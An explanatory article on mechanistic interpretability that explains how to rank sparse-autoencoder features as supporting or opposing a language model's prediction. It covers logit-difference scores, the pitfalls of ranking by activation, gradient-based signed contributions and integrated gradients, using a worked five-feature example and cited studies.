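# Ranking a model's features as supporting or opposing a prediction, and testing the ranking by ablation

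## Features, activations and the score of a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the model computes those probabilities from the text. Researchers in this field often take one prompt and one predicted token and ask what inside the model led to that prediction. They often answer with a short list of features, which are units of internal activity that each seem to represent something a person can name, such as sadness or the state of California. They class some of these features as supporting the prediction and others as opposing it.

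Ranking features as supporting or opposing a prediction requires both a method for splitting the model's internal state into features and a number that represents the prediction. The choice of method and number affects which features are classed as supporting and which as opposing.

### From activation vector to probabilities

For each token of the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer's addition stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and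 colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector *x* at the final token position and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector *u* for each token in the vocabulary. The result for token *t* is that token's logit, a number that can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. A function called the softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

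$$\ell_t = u_t \cdot x, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

The first formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model uses it, by a factor that depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights and leave out this changing factor.

With that caveat, if the final vector is a sum of parts, each logit is a sum of contributions from those parts. For a vector from the middle of the model, a researcher has to estimate or measure each part's effect on the logits, because the layers in between do more than add their inputs.

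### Splitting the vector into features

Individual neurons are poor units for analysing a model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A feature in this sense is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the problem is to find these directions.

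A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for finding them. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on a large collection of vectors from a finished language model. Its first half, the encoder, maps a vector to a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Together they give a decomposition of the vector at one token position:

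$$x = b + \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

Here *b* is a vector that is the same for every input. The activation *aᵢ* measures how strongly feature *i* is present at this position, and is zero or positive. The decoder direction *dᵢ* is the vector that feature *i* adds per unit of activation, and does not change between texts. The reconstruction error *e* is whatever the sum does not reproduce.

The dictionary usually contains far more directions than the vector has dimensions, but few features are active on any one token, so the list of candidates is short. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.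 Among current open releases, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features for seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active at a time.

The sizes of activations can be compared only once the lengths of their decoder directions are fixed, because doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the product *aᵢdᵢ* unchanged. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition with directions of length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary in training and then multiply each activation by the length of its direction, which is equivalent.

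The SAE is trained to rebuild vectors with few active features, and its training does not use the model's subsequent predictions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage, because the features' effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that a feature can be large in the decomposition without mattering to the prediction under study.

The error term *e* is easy to overlook but can be substantial. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance of Claude 3 Sonnet's vectors, which leaves up to 35% in *e*. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on two released SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained with an average of 38 active features, and the other leaves about 19% with 76, so doubling the number of active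 features explained only about four more percentage points of the variance.

Variance is an imperfect guide to what the model loses. A more direct check is to replace the original vector with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for a 16-million-feature SAE in GPT-4. The predictions worsened to the level expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a measure whose zero point is the model with that vector set to zero, but this measure is more flattering because zeroing the vector does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The compute figure is a reason for caution when explaining a prediction by features, because some of what drives the output may be in *e*, where it belongs to no feature and cannot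 appear in any ranking of them.

### The TopK rule and a top-K ranking

SAEs differ in how they keep the number of active features low. The designs of Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues add a penalty on the activations during training. The penalty has a side effect, which Gao and colleagues describe: it pulls all activations towards zero, including those of features that ought to be strongly active. They use a rule called TopK instead. The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

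$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

The SAE's makers choose *k* before training, and it applies to every token of every text. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, uses SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 features and a *k* of 32. Gao and colleagues concede that forcing every token to use the same number is probably not ideal. Other SAEs let the number of active features vary from token to token. For example, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models that use a rule called JumpReLU, under which a feature is active whenever its value passes a threshold.

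A top-K ranking is a list that a researcher makes to explain one prediction, by sorting the active features by some measure and keeping the first K. The measure might be activation or an estimate of each feature's effect. K is usually the number of rows a person is willing to read, and it is different from the SAE's *k*, which is the number of features active at each token. If a prompt has twelve tokens and the SAE has a *k* of 32, the prompt has 384 active entries at one layer, counting a feature again at each position where it is active. A top-10 ranking shows ten of them.

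The TopK rule sets the activation of any feature it does not select to zero, so that feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, and anything it might have captured goes into the error. A feature left out of a researcher's ranking was still active, so it added its vector to the reconstruction and may have pushed the prediction in either direction.

### Reducing a prediction to one score

A language model outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands. Any feature with an effect raises some of these probabilities and lowers others, so to say whether a feature supports the prediction, researchers must first choose a single number, called the score, and check whether the feature raises it.

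As a score, the probability of the predicted token responds very unevenly to changes in the token's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite parts of a model's internal state, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This is a particular problem when searching for features that oppose the prediction. If the model already gives a token 99%, removing an opposing feature can add at most one percentage point, however strong the feature's effect was.

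The same problem exists at the bottom of the scale, where probabilities are close to 0. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between token positions) that push against the correct name. To detect such heads, they changed the prompt so that the model no longer favoured that name, then restored one head at a time to its original state and measured the change in the score. They first used the probability of the correct name as the score. Its average after the prompt change was 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too close to the average head's effect to stand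 out, and the experiment missed it. The same experiment detected both heads when the score was the logit difference.

The logit difference is the logit of the predicted token *r* minus the logit of a named rival *s*:

$$S = \ell_r - \ell_s = \ln\frac{p_r}{p_s}$$

The second equality follows from the softmax formula. A score of zero means the two tokens are equally probable, and each unit increase multiplies the odds of *r* over the other token by about 2.7. The score has no upper or lower limit. It is nearly linear in the residual stream, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a natural unit for a model that works by adding vectors.

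A single logit has some of these advantages, but its zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raised every logit by one would appear to support the prediction without affecting it. Subtracting a rival token's logit fixes this and also cancels any other effect the two tokens share. In the sentence about John and Mary, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a component that only makes names more likely doesn't change the score.

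This cancellation is useful, but it makes the result depend on the choice of rival. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt in which a man says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and scored "sad" against "happy". Another prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The score was "Sacramento" minus "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among capitals, and the features with the largest effects included ones for California and Los Angeles. They call this example somewhat cherry-picked. With other rivals, the analysis could bring up features for trivia questions or geography in general, which they suspect steer the model towards naming a city rather than continuing the sentence in some other way. Such a feature helps to produce the answer, but it raises "Sacramento" and "Albany" alike, so it would hardly affect a score that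 compares the two.

A researcher who has no particular rival token in mind can subtract an average logit instead. Templeton and colleagues mention the mean logit of all tokens as an alternative baseline. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), which deals with multiple-choice questions, compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean over all four options. The paper's reason is that some components help the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, which the correct answer's own logit would not show. Other measures, such as the KL divergence, use the whole distribution. The KL divergence grows as the output moves away from the original in any direction, so it is good for detecting that a feature matters but cannot show whether the feature supports or opposes the prediction.

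The logit difference can rise because the predicted token's logit rose or because the rival's fell, and the difference alone doesn't show which happened. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the two logits separately, which takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. They still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, and it seems the right default for sorting features by the direction of their effect.

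### A worked example with five features

Once a prediction has a score, we can ask specifically which active features raised that score, which lowered it, and how we would know.

Suppose that five SAE features, A to E, are active at the last token of a prompt, and that the score is the logit of the predicted token minus the logit of one rival token.

| Feature | Activation | Change in the score per unit of activation |
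|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | +0.5 |
| C | 4 | −0.25 |
| D | 2 | +1.25 |
| E | 1 | −2 |

The example is deliberately simpler than any real model. Each unit of a feature's activation always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other features are doing, and neither the constant vector nor the reconstruction error has any effect on it. The score is then the sum of each activation times its change per unit:

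$$S = (10 \times 0) + (6 \times 0.5) + (4 \times -0.25) + (2 \times 1.25) + (1 \times -2) = 2.5$$

A score of 2.5 means the predicted token is about twelve times as probable as its rival. Feature A contributes zero to this score, but it may still affect the model's output, either by raising the logits of both tokens equally or by changing only the logits of other tokens.

In a real model, the activations come directly from the encoder, but the values in the right-hand column are harder to get. A researcher has to estimate them from a gradient, or remove features and run the model again to see how the score changes.

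## Ranking features by how strongly they are active

The simplest way to rank the active features is to sort them by activation, ignoring how much each one changes the score. Readers can easily mistake this ranking for a list of what caused the prediction, because the top features are usually the most visibly related to the text.

### The procedure

A researcher runs the prompt through the model, takes one layer's vector at each token position, and passes each vector through the SAE's encoder. This gives a table of activations with one row per token and one column per feature. If the decoder directions differ in length, the researcher multiplies each activation by the length of its feature's decoder direction.

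The next decision is which positions to include. The last position alone is a natural choice, because the model computes the next token's logits there. Including earlier positions also makes sense, because attention can carry information from them to the last one. With several positions, each feature needs a single number, usually its maximum or its mean over the *T* positions:

$$M_i^{\max} = \max_t a_{i,t}, \qquad M_i^{\mathrm{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}$$

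The researcher then sorts the features by this number and keeps the first K.

Ranking features by their maximum activation instead of their mean can reverse the order. Suppose a prompt has twelve tokens. One feature has an activation of 12 at a single token and zero elsewhere, while another has an activation of 3 at every token. The first ranks higher by maximum (12 against 3), but the second ranks higher by mean (3 against 1). Using the maximum favours features that respond to one particular word, while using the mean favours features that are always on.

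### The argument from length

The argument for treating the K most active features as the K most important assumes that decoder directions have about equal length, so a feature with a larger activation adds a longer vector to the residual stream. It also assumes that adding a longer vector changes later computation more. Researchers seldom state this argument, but some rely on its conclusion. For example, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the features with the largest share of total activation as "those contributing most to model computation", though they also acknowledge that a feature's causal role depends on how later layers use it.

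The first premise is correct. The activation equals the length of the vector that the feature adds, either when the directions have length one or after the multiplication above.

The second premise is false, because the effect of an addition also depends on its direction. Let *g* be the gradient of the score with respect to the vector *x*. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For a small addition along a decoder direction of length one, the change in the score is approximately

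$$\Delta S \approx g \cdot (a_i d_i) = a_i \,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where *θᵢ* is the angle between the feature's direction and the gradient. At a given position the length of *g* is the same for every feature, so features differ in two respects, activation and cosine. A magnitude ranking uses the activation and ignores the cosine, which can be zero and whose sign determines whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

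The cosine can easily outweigh the activation. In Gemma-2-2B the vector has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/48, positive or negative. A feature with an activation of 48 and a random direction would therefore move the score about as much as a feature with an activation of 1 that points exactly along the gradient.

The number of directions that have no effect depends on what counts as an effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B affect the output on general text. This fits poorly with the paper's starting claim that perturbing most directions leaves the output unchanged, although the estimate is very uncertain (545 to 5,130, which extends past the number of dimensions available). The estimate covers all the logits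 over many texts. By contrast, a single score on a single prompt has only one gradient at each position, and changes perpendicular to that gradient leave the score unchanged to a first approximation.

The five-feature example shows what this does to a ranking. The contribution here is the activation times the change in the score per unit.

| Feature | Activation | Rank by activation | Contribution to the score | Rank by size of contribution |
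|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | +3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | +2.5 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

Feature A comes first even though it contributes nothing to the score. A top-3 list by activation would show A, B and C. It would leave out D and the last-ranked feature, E, which lowers the score by 2, more than any other feature does. Ranking by activation also couldn't separate supporting features from opposing ones, since all five activations are positive.

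The length of the vector a feature adds matters in one way that doesn't depend on its direction. Layer normalisation divides the total vector by a measure of its size, so adding a very long vector shrinks everything else in the total. This weakens both supporters and opposers, which makes the long feature influential without making it either one.

### Features that rank high on almost any prompt

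Some features rank high by magnitude for reasons that have little to do with the prediction, and the first token of a text is a common cause. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs for GPT-2 small always learned a feature for the first position. This feature is active on about 30% of tokens, mostly at low values that they could not interpret, but its large values, between 14.6 and 14.8, always occur on the first token. A ranking by maximum activation over all positions therefore gives this feature about the same high score on every text.

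Other features are active nearly everywhere. The two most frequently active features in the same SAEs track position in the text. One grows stronger towards the end and the other towards the beginning. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, typically 0.02% to 0.04% of features are active on more than 90% of tokens. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is three to seven features, which could take up much of a top-10 list. In the most extreme SAE, the share was 10%. These features may well matter to the model, but they are poor explanations of one prediction because they appear for almost any other prediction too.

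Frequently active features also show that a positive activation does not mean a feature supports a prediction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that these features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, in both GPT-2 and Gemma models and under both the TopK and JumpReLU rules. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose an SAE whose activations cannot be negative has to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The best solution uses one feature if the quantity is rarely present, but two features with opposite directions, one for each sign, if it is nearly always present. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. Both features in a pair have positive activations, but to a first approximation they push any score in opposite directions.

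Massive activations cause the most severe distortion. These are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the vector at a few token positions, often including the first. Early layers produce them, and they draw the model's attention to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan examined ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the three models for which they report the count, about 63 of the 64 active features in a TopK SAE pointed at least slightly towards PC1 at the affected tokens. A ranking that includes these positions therefore contains many features that all help to reconstruct the same direction.

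The activations of these features can also be larger than what they represent. The TopK rule limits how many features are active but does not penalize large activations. For example, two features whose directions lie 80 degrees to either side of PC1 can exactly reconstruct a vector of length 1 along PC1 if each has an activation of about 2.9, because their parts perpendicular to PC1 cancel. A single feature along PC1 would need an activation of 1. Both solutions are perfect by the SAE's training objective, so a magnitude ranking partly reflects which one training happened to find. Delisle and Tan measured this cancellation by dividing the total of the perpendicular parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their vector sum. For the PC1-leaning features, the ratio was about 2 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with slightly under 1 for random sets of features.

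They then asked whether retraining the SAE produces the same most important features. They ranked features by their effect on the model's predictions rather than by activation. They set each feature to zero in turn, recorded how much the predictions worsened on average, and took the 50 features with the largest effect. Their measure, top-50 sharing, is the percentage of these 50 that have a close match (a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) in a second SAE, trained on the same data from a different random start.

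Top-50 sharing was 5.5% in GPT-2, although 47% of the features in the whole dictionary had a match. It was 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 4% in Pythia-6.9B, and 87% and 92% in the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for less of the variance. The low figures come mostly from features that together rebuild PC1. Their sideways parts cancel, so setting one feature to zero leaves its partner's sideways part in the vector. In GPT-2, removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 features reproduced 97% of the total damage. Even a measured effect can therefore come from how the SAE happened to divide up a vector. The experiment doesn't show how many of the same features would lead a ranking by activation, but the large values and the cancellation affect both kinds of ranking.

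Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. A more general remedy is to drop from the ranking every feature whose direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use, and top-50 sharing among the rest was 77.5% to 96%. Delisle and Tan tested the filter on ablation rankings, but it needs only the decoder directions and PC1, so it would be just as easy to apply to activation rankings.

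### Concentration and frequency

Even without massive activations, a small part of the dictionary accounts for most of the activation. Zhang and Wang added up each feature's activation over a large sample of text. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the features (about 540 in a dictionary of 16,384) accounted for half of the total, 11.8% for three quarters and 26.6% for nine tenths. On a single input, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

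These figures measure only the encoder's output. They would be the same if the model ignored the most active features completely, so they don't show that a few features have most of the effect on its predictions. The most active features are also slightly harder to label. Zhang and Wang had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to put three examples in order of activation. The second model got the order exactly right in 61.8% of cases for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and in 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, given that guessing would succeed one time in six, but it goes against the idea that the strongest features are the clearest.

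Sarkar and Deka compared how often a feature is active with whether it belongs to what they call the causal set, meaning the features that score high under attribution patching. This method uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a change without making it. Their score for a feature is the average size of its activation times the corresponding gradient. They tested 20 SAEs of four kinds. The correlation between frequency and membership of the causal set was +0.74 for TopK SAEs, but between −0.70 and −0.10 for the other three kinds (standard ReLU, gated and p-anneal), where rarely active features were more likely to be in the set.

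They attribute the difference to the TopK rule, which keeps only the largest values and so ties how often a feature is active to the average size of its activation. The score includes the activation as a factor, so frequent features in a TopK SAE tend to score higher. The positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that frequent features have more influence on the model, although someone who had studied only TopK SAEs could easily have drawn that conclusion.

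Calling this score "causal" overstates what it measures. In the paper's own checks, the estimates correlated at 0.84 with the results of exact activation patching, but at only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero. Their correlation with the effects of setting features to their mean was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero.

The same work also compares how many features are ever active with how many pass the causal threshold. Going from 16,384 to about one million features in Gemma-2-2B multiplied the number ever active by 15.6 and the number passing the threshold by 4.35. If that is right, most of the features a larger dictionary adds have little estimated effect, and a list of active features becomes a worse guide to which features affect the prediction as dictionaries grow. The 4.35 figure is sensitive to the threshold. It ranged from 3 to 21 over the five thresholds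 the authors tried, and failed the robustness criterion they had set in advance.

### Features that describe the input and features that change the output

A feature can be strongly active because it detects something in the text, which may not be what the model is about to write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define two scores based on this distinction. Both scores start from the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find which tokens the feature would promote if no later layer changed its effect. The 20 most promoted tokens form a list *L*.

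The input score uses texts on which the feature is strongly active. From each text they take the token with the highest activation, which gives a set *T*, and compute the fraction of *T* that also appears in *L*:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation present. They then find the token in *L* that the model ranks highest, with rank *r* in a vocabulary of size *V* and probability *p*, and compare the result with the unmodified run:

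$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{after}} - P_{\mathrm{before}}$$

They computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

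The distinction mattered for steering, in which a researcher strengthens a feature to push the model's text towards a concept. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average number of concept-related tokens per generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE results. Part of this improvement comes from their setup, because it scored higher than the published results even without the filter. Adding the filter raised their score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

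These results are good evidence that what activates a feature is a weak guide to what the feature does, but they do not justify ignoring every feature with a low output score. For example, one layer-8 feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The output score does not capture this effect because it is based only on the feature's own tokens, which are all variants of "primary". If the prediction under study were "school" after "primary", this feature could be an important supporter. The score is also computed by forcing a feature far above its usual level on an unrelated prompt, so it measures what the feature can do rather than what it did in a particular case.

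### What a large activation does establish

Activation is still useful for narrowing down the candidates. A feature with zero activation at a position adds nothing to the vector there, so there is nothing to ablate and the feature can't be a supporter or an opposer at that position. Keeping only the active features reduces a dictionary of tens of thousands to perhaps a few hundred candidates on a short prompt. This takes one run of the model and the encoder, with no need to compute a gradient or choose a rival token.

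Ranking by magnitude is also reasonable for a different purpose, which is finding the features that make up most of the vector. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and have length one, leaving a feature out of the reconstruction adds roughly the square of its activation to the squared error, so keeping the most active features keeps the error low.

A feature's score by the formula above is at most its activation times the length of the gradient, because a cosine is never larger than 1. At a single position, a feature with a thousandth of the largest activation can have at most a thousandth of the score that the most active feature would have if it pointed exactly along the gradient. A researcher can use this limit to discard very weak features before running tests that take more computation. The limit is much less useful for choosing ten features out of a few hundred, because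 activations near the cutoff are often similar and the cosines can differ by far more.

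## Signed contributions and what makes a feature a supporter or an opposer

The five-feature example specified how much each unit of a feature's activation changes the score. In a real model, researchers estimate that number from a gradient. Multiplying it by the feature's activation gives a signed contribution. The feature is a supporter if its contribution is positive and an opposer if it is negative.

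### From a gradient to a signed contribution

The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve near a point with its tangent line. Take feature *i* at one token position and change its activation from *aᵢ* to a reference value *rᵢ*, most simply zero. Everything else in the decomposition stays the same, including the reconstruction error. The vector *x* then changes by (*rᵢ* − *aᵢ*)*dᵢ*, and the new score is approximately

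$$S\big(x + (r_i - a_i)\,d_i\big) \approx S(x) + (r_i - a_i)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

where *g* is again the gradient of the score. The last factor is the feature's slope, the change in the score per unit of activation. The signed contribution is the slope times the distance from the reference value:

$$s_i = g \cdot d_i, \qquad c_i = s_i\,(a_i - r_i)$$

A feature's signed contribution is an estimate of how far the score would fall if the feature's activation were set to its reference value. A feature with a positive contribution is a candidate supporter, and one with a negative contribution is a candidate opposer. They are only candidates because nobody has yet removed the feature and measured how the score changes.

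The calculation takes little compute. One run of the model and one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, give *g* at every token position. Each feature then takes one dot product. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, note that if the software recomputes the error as the original vector minus the reconstruction, any change in a feature causes an equal and opposite change in the error. The two changes cancel, and every slope comes out as zero. They avoid this by treating the error as a constant.

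Researchers use this formula with different scores and reference values. Templeton and colleagues use a logit difference and a reference of zero, so a feature's contribution is the slope times its activation. Marks and colleagues often use pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and take the feature's activation on the second as the reference for the first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use the feature's average activation over a large set of prompts. The reference can change the sign of a contribution because it determines whether *aᵢ* − *rᵢ* is positive.

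Sign conventions also differ. Dupre la Tour and Mossing start from the model's loss on a completion, which falls as the completion becomes more probable, so they put a minus sign in front of the product. Marks and colleagues subtract the score before the intervention from the score after it, so setting a supporter to zero gives a negative number. But in their grammar experiments, the score is the wrong verb form minus the right one, so helpful features get positive numbers. Comparing signed rankings from two papers therefore requires checking the direction of each subtraction first.

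### Two lists instead of one

With a reference of zero, the five features have contributions of 0, +3, −1, +2.5 and −2. Their order depends heavily on what we sort by.

| Place | By activation | By signed contribution | By absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10) | B (+3) | B (3) |
| 2 | B (6) | D (+2.5) | D (2.5) |
| 3 | C (4) | A (0) | E (2) |
| 4 | D (2) | C (−1) | C (1) |
| 5 | E (1) | E (−2) | A (0) |

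Sorting by signed contribution puts the opposers at the bottom. A top-3 list would contain B, D and A, even though A has no effect on the score, and would leave out E, the strongest opposer. Sorting by absolute value brings E into the top three, but a top-2 list would still contain only supporters. If the list drops the signs, readers also can't tell that E opposes the prediction. Two separate lists avoid these problems, with B and D as candidate supporters and E and C as candidate opposers.

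Leaving out the opposers changes the explanation a lot. B and D contribute +5.5 together, which alone would make the predicted token about 245 times as probable as its rival. C and E contribute −3, which lowers the total to +2.5 and the actual ratio to about 12.

Ranking features by activation instead of contribution changes the order in real models as well. For the prompt about John, who wants to be alone, Templeton and colleagues found that the two features that contributed most to "sad" over "happy" were one for needing time alone and one for sadness. Several of the most active features responded to the marker at the start of the text. After those, the most active feature was again the one for needing time alone, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". The sadness feature, which seems closest to an explanation of the answer, was not among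 these three.

Methods differ in how they treat features with negative contributions. Marks and colleagues keep every feature whose absolute effect passes a threshold, including strong opposers, and colour the helpful ones blue and the counterproductive ones red in their diagrams. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare contributions to misaligned and acceptable completions of the same prompt, and take the 100 features with the largest difference. This is sensible for finding features that drive the misaligned behaviour, but it would miss those that hold it back, which would be at the other end of the list.

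McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, warn that methods that look only for components that help with a task can miss the negative ones and so describe the model unfaithfully. Marks and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a chosen set of features by replacing everything outside it with average values and computing the share of the full model's performance that remains, which is ideally 1. If we use zero instead of averages in the five-feature example, B and D alone give 5.5 / 2.5 = 2.2, which is far above 1 because the set contains no opposers.

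### Direct effects, total effects and possible effects

The slope in the derivation covers every route from the feature to the score, including those through later layers. Direct logit attribution is a simpler measure that follows only one route. It takes the vector the feature adds and multiplies it by the difference between the output vectors of the two tokens, as if there were no later layers:

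$$\mathrm{DLA}_i = (u_r - u_s) \cdot (a_i d_i)$$

This applies the logit lens to one feature and two tokens. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of product to measure how strongly an attention head writes a name into the output. They note that the products are not on the right scale, because the model applies layer normalisation before computing the logits, but they found that more exact versions were complicated and gave similar results.

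Direct logit attribution and the total effect can have opposite signs. Suppose feature C has an activation of 4 and a slope of −0.25, which is the sum of +0.10 on the direct route and −0.35 through a later layer that responds to C by promoting the rival token. Direct logit attribution gives +0.4, which makes C look like a supporter, but the full slope times the activation gives −1, which makes it an opposer. Direct logit attribution is also zero for every feature at an earlier token position, even if the prediction depends on it, because such a feature can affect the last position only through attention.

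For components near the end of the model, most of the effect may be direct. McDougall and colleagues checked this for one attention head in GPT-2 small's second-to-last layer and found that most of its effect on the loss was direct. For a feature in the middle of a model, the total effect is the safer choice.

Researchers also sometimes rank features by the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the activation. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient is best for finding features that could steer the model towards a completion, while the product of the two is best for estimating which features caused a completion the model actually produced. They therefore suggest computing contributions on text that the model itself has written.

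The table compares the measures for feature C and a new feature, F, which has a slope of −3 but is inactive on the prompt. The reference is zero.

| Measure | Formula | Feature C | Feature F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | (*uᵣ* − *uₛ*) · *aᵢdᵢ* | +0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | (*g* · *dᵢ*)*aᵢ* | −1 | 0 |
| Bare gradient | *g* · *dᵢ* | −0.25 | −3 |

By the bare gradient, F would be the strongest opposer of all, although it played no part in this prediction.

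### When the gradient changes along the way

The Taylor formula is exact only if the slope stays the same between the feature's activation and its reference value. In real models the slope changes, and often the curve levels off, so the slope at the actual activation is close to zero. A change in slope can also give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose feature B, with its activation of 6, raises the score by 1 per unit up to an activation of 4 and lowers it by 0.5 per unit after that. Its true effect is 4 − 1 = +3, as before. But its slope at 6 is −0.5, so the formula gives −0.5 × 6 = −3 and wrongly classifies B as an opposer.

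Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole distance. Marks and colleagues use a version with *N* = 10 steps:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = (a_i - r_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\,r_i + \frac{k}{N}(a_i - r_i)}$$

For feature B, the ten steps are at activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, and so on up to 5.4. The slope is +1 at seven of them and −0.5 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.55 and the estimate is 6 × 0.55 = +3.3. With more steps, the estimate would approach the exact value of +3.

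This method is unnecessary for a single feature, because one run without the feature gives the exact answer. It is useful because the same ten steps can cover all the features of a layer. Features in different layers need separate runs when one affects the other, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the model. Moving all the features of a layer together can also reduce accuracy, because each slope is then measured with the other features partly removed, and the result may not match the effect of removing one feature at a time.

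Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact interventions on 30 prompts in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The one-step formula was accurate for most SAE features. It underestimated effects in the early residual stream and in the first MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately), and integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. This suggests that the one-step formula is a reasonable start for features in later layers, although larger models have far more layers in which the slope can change.

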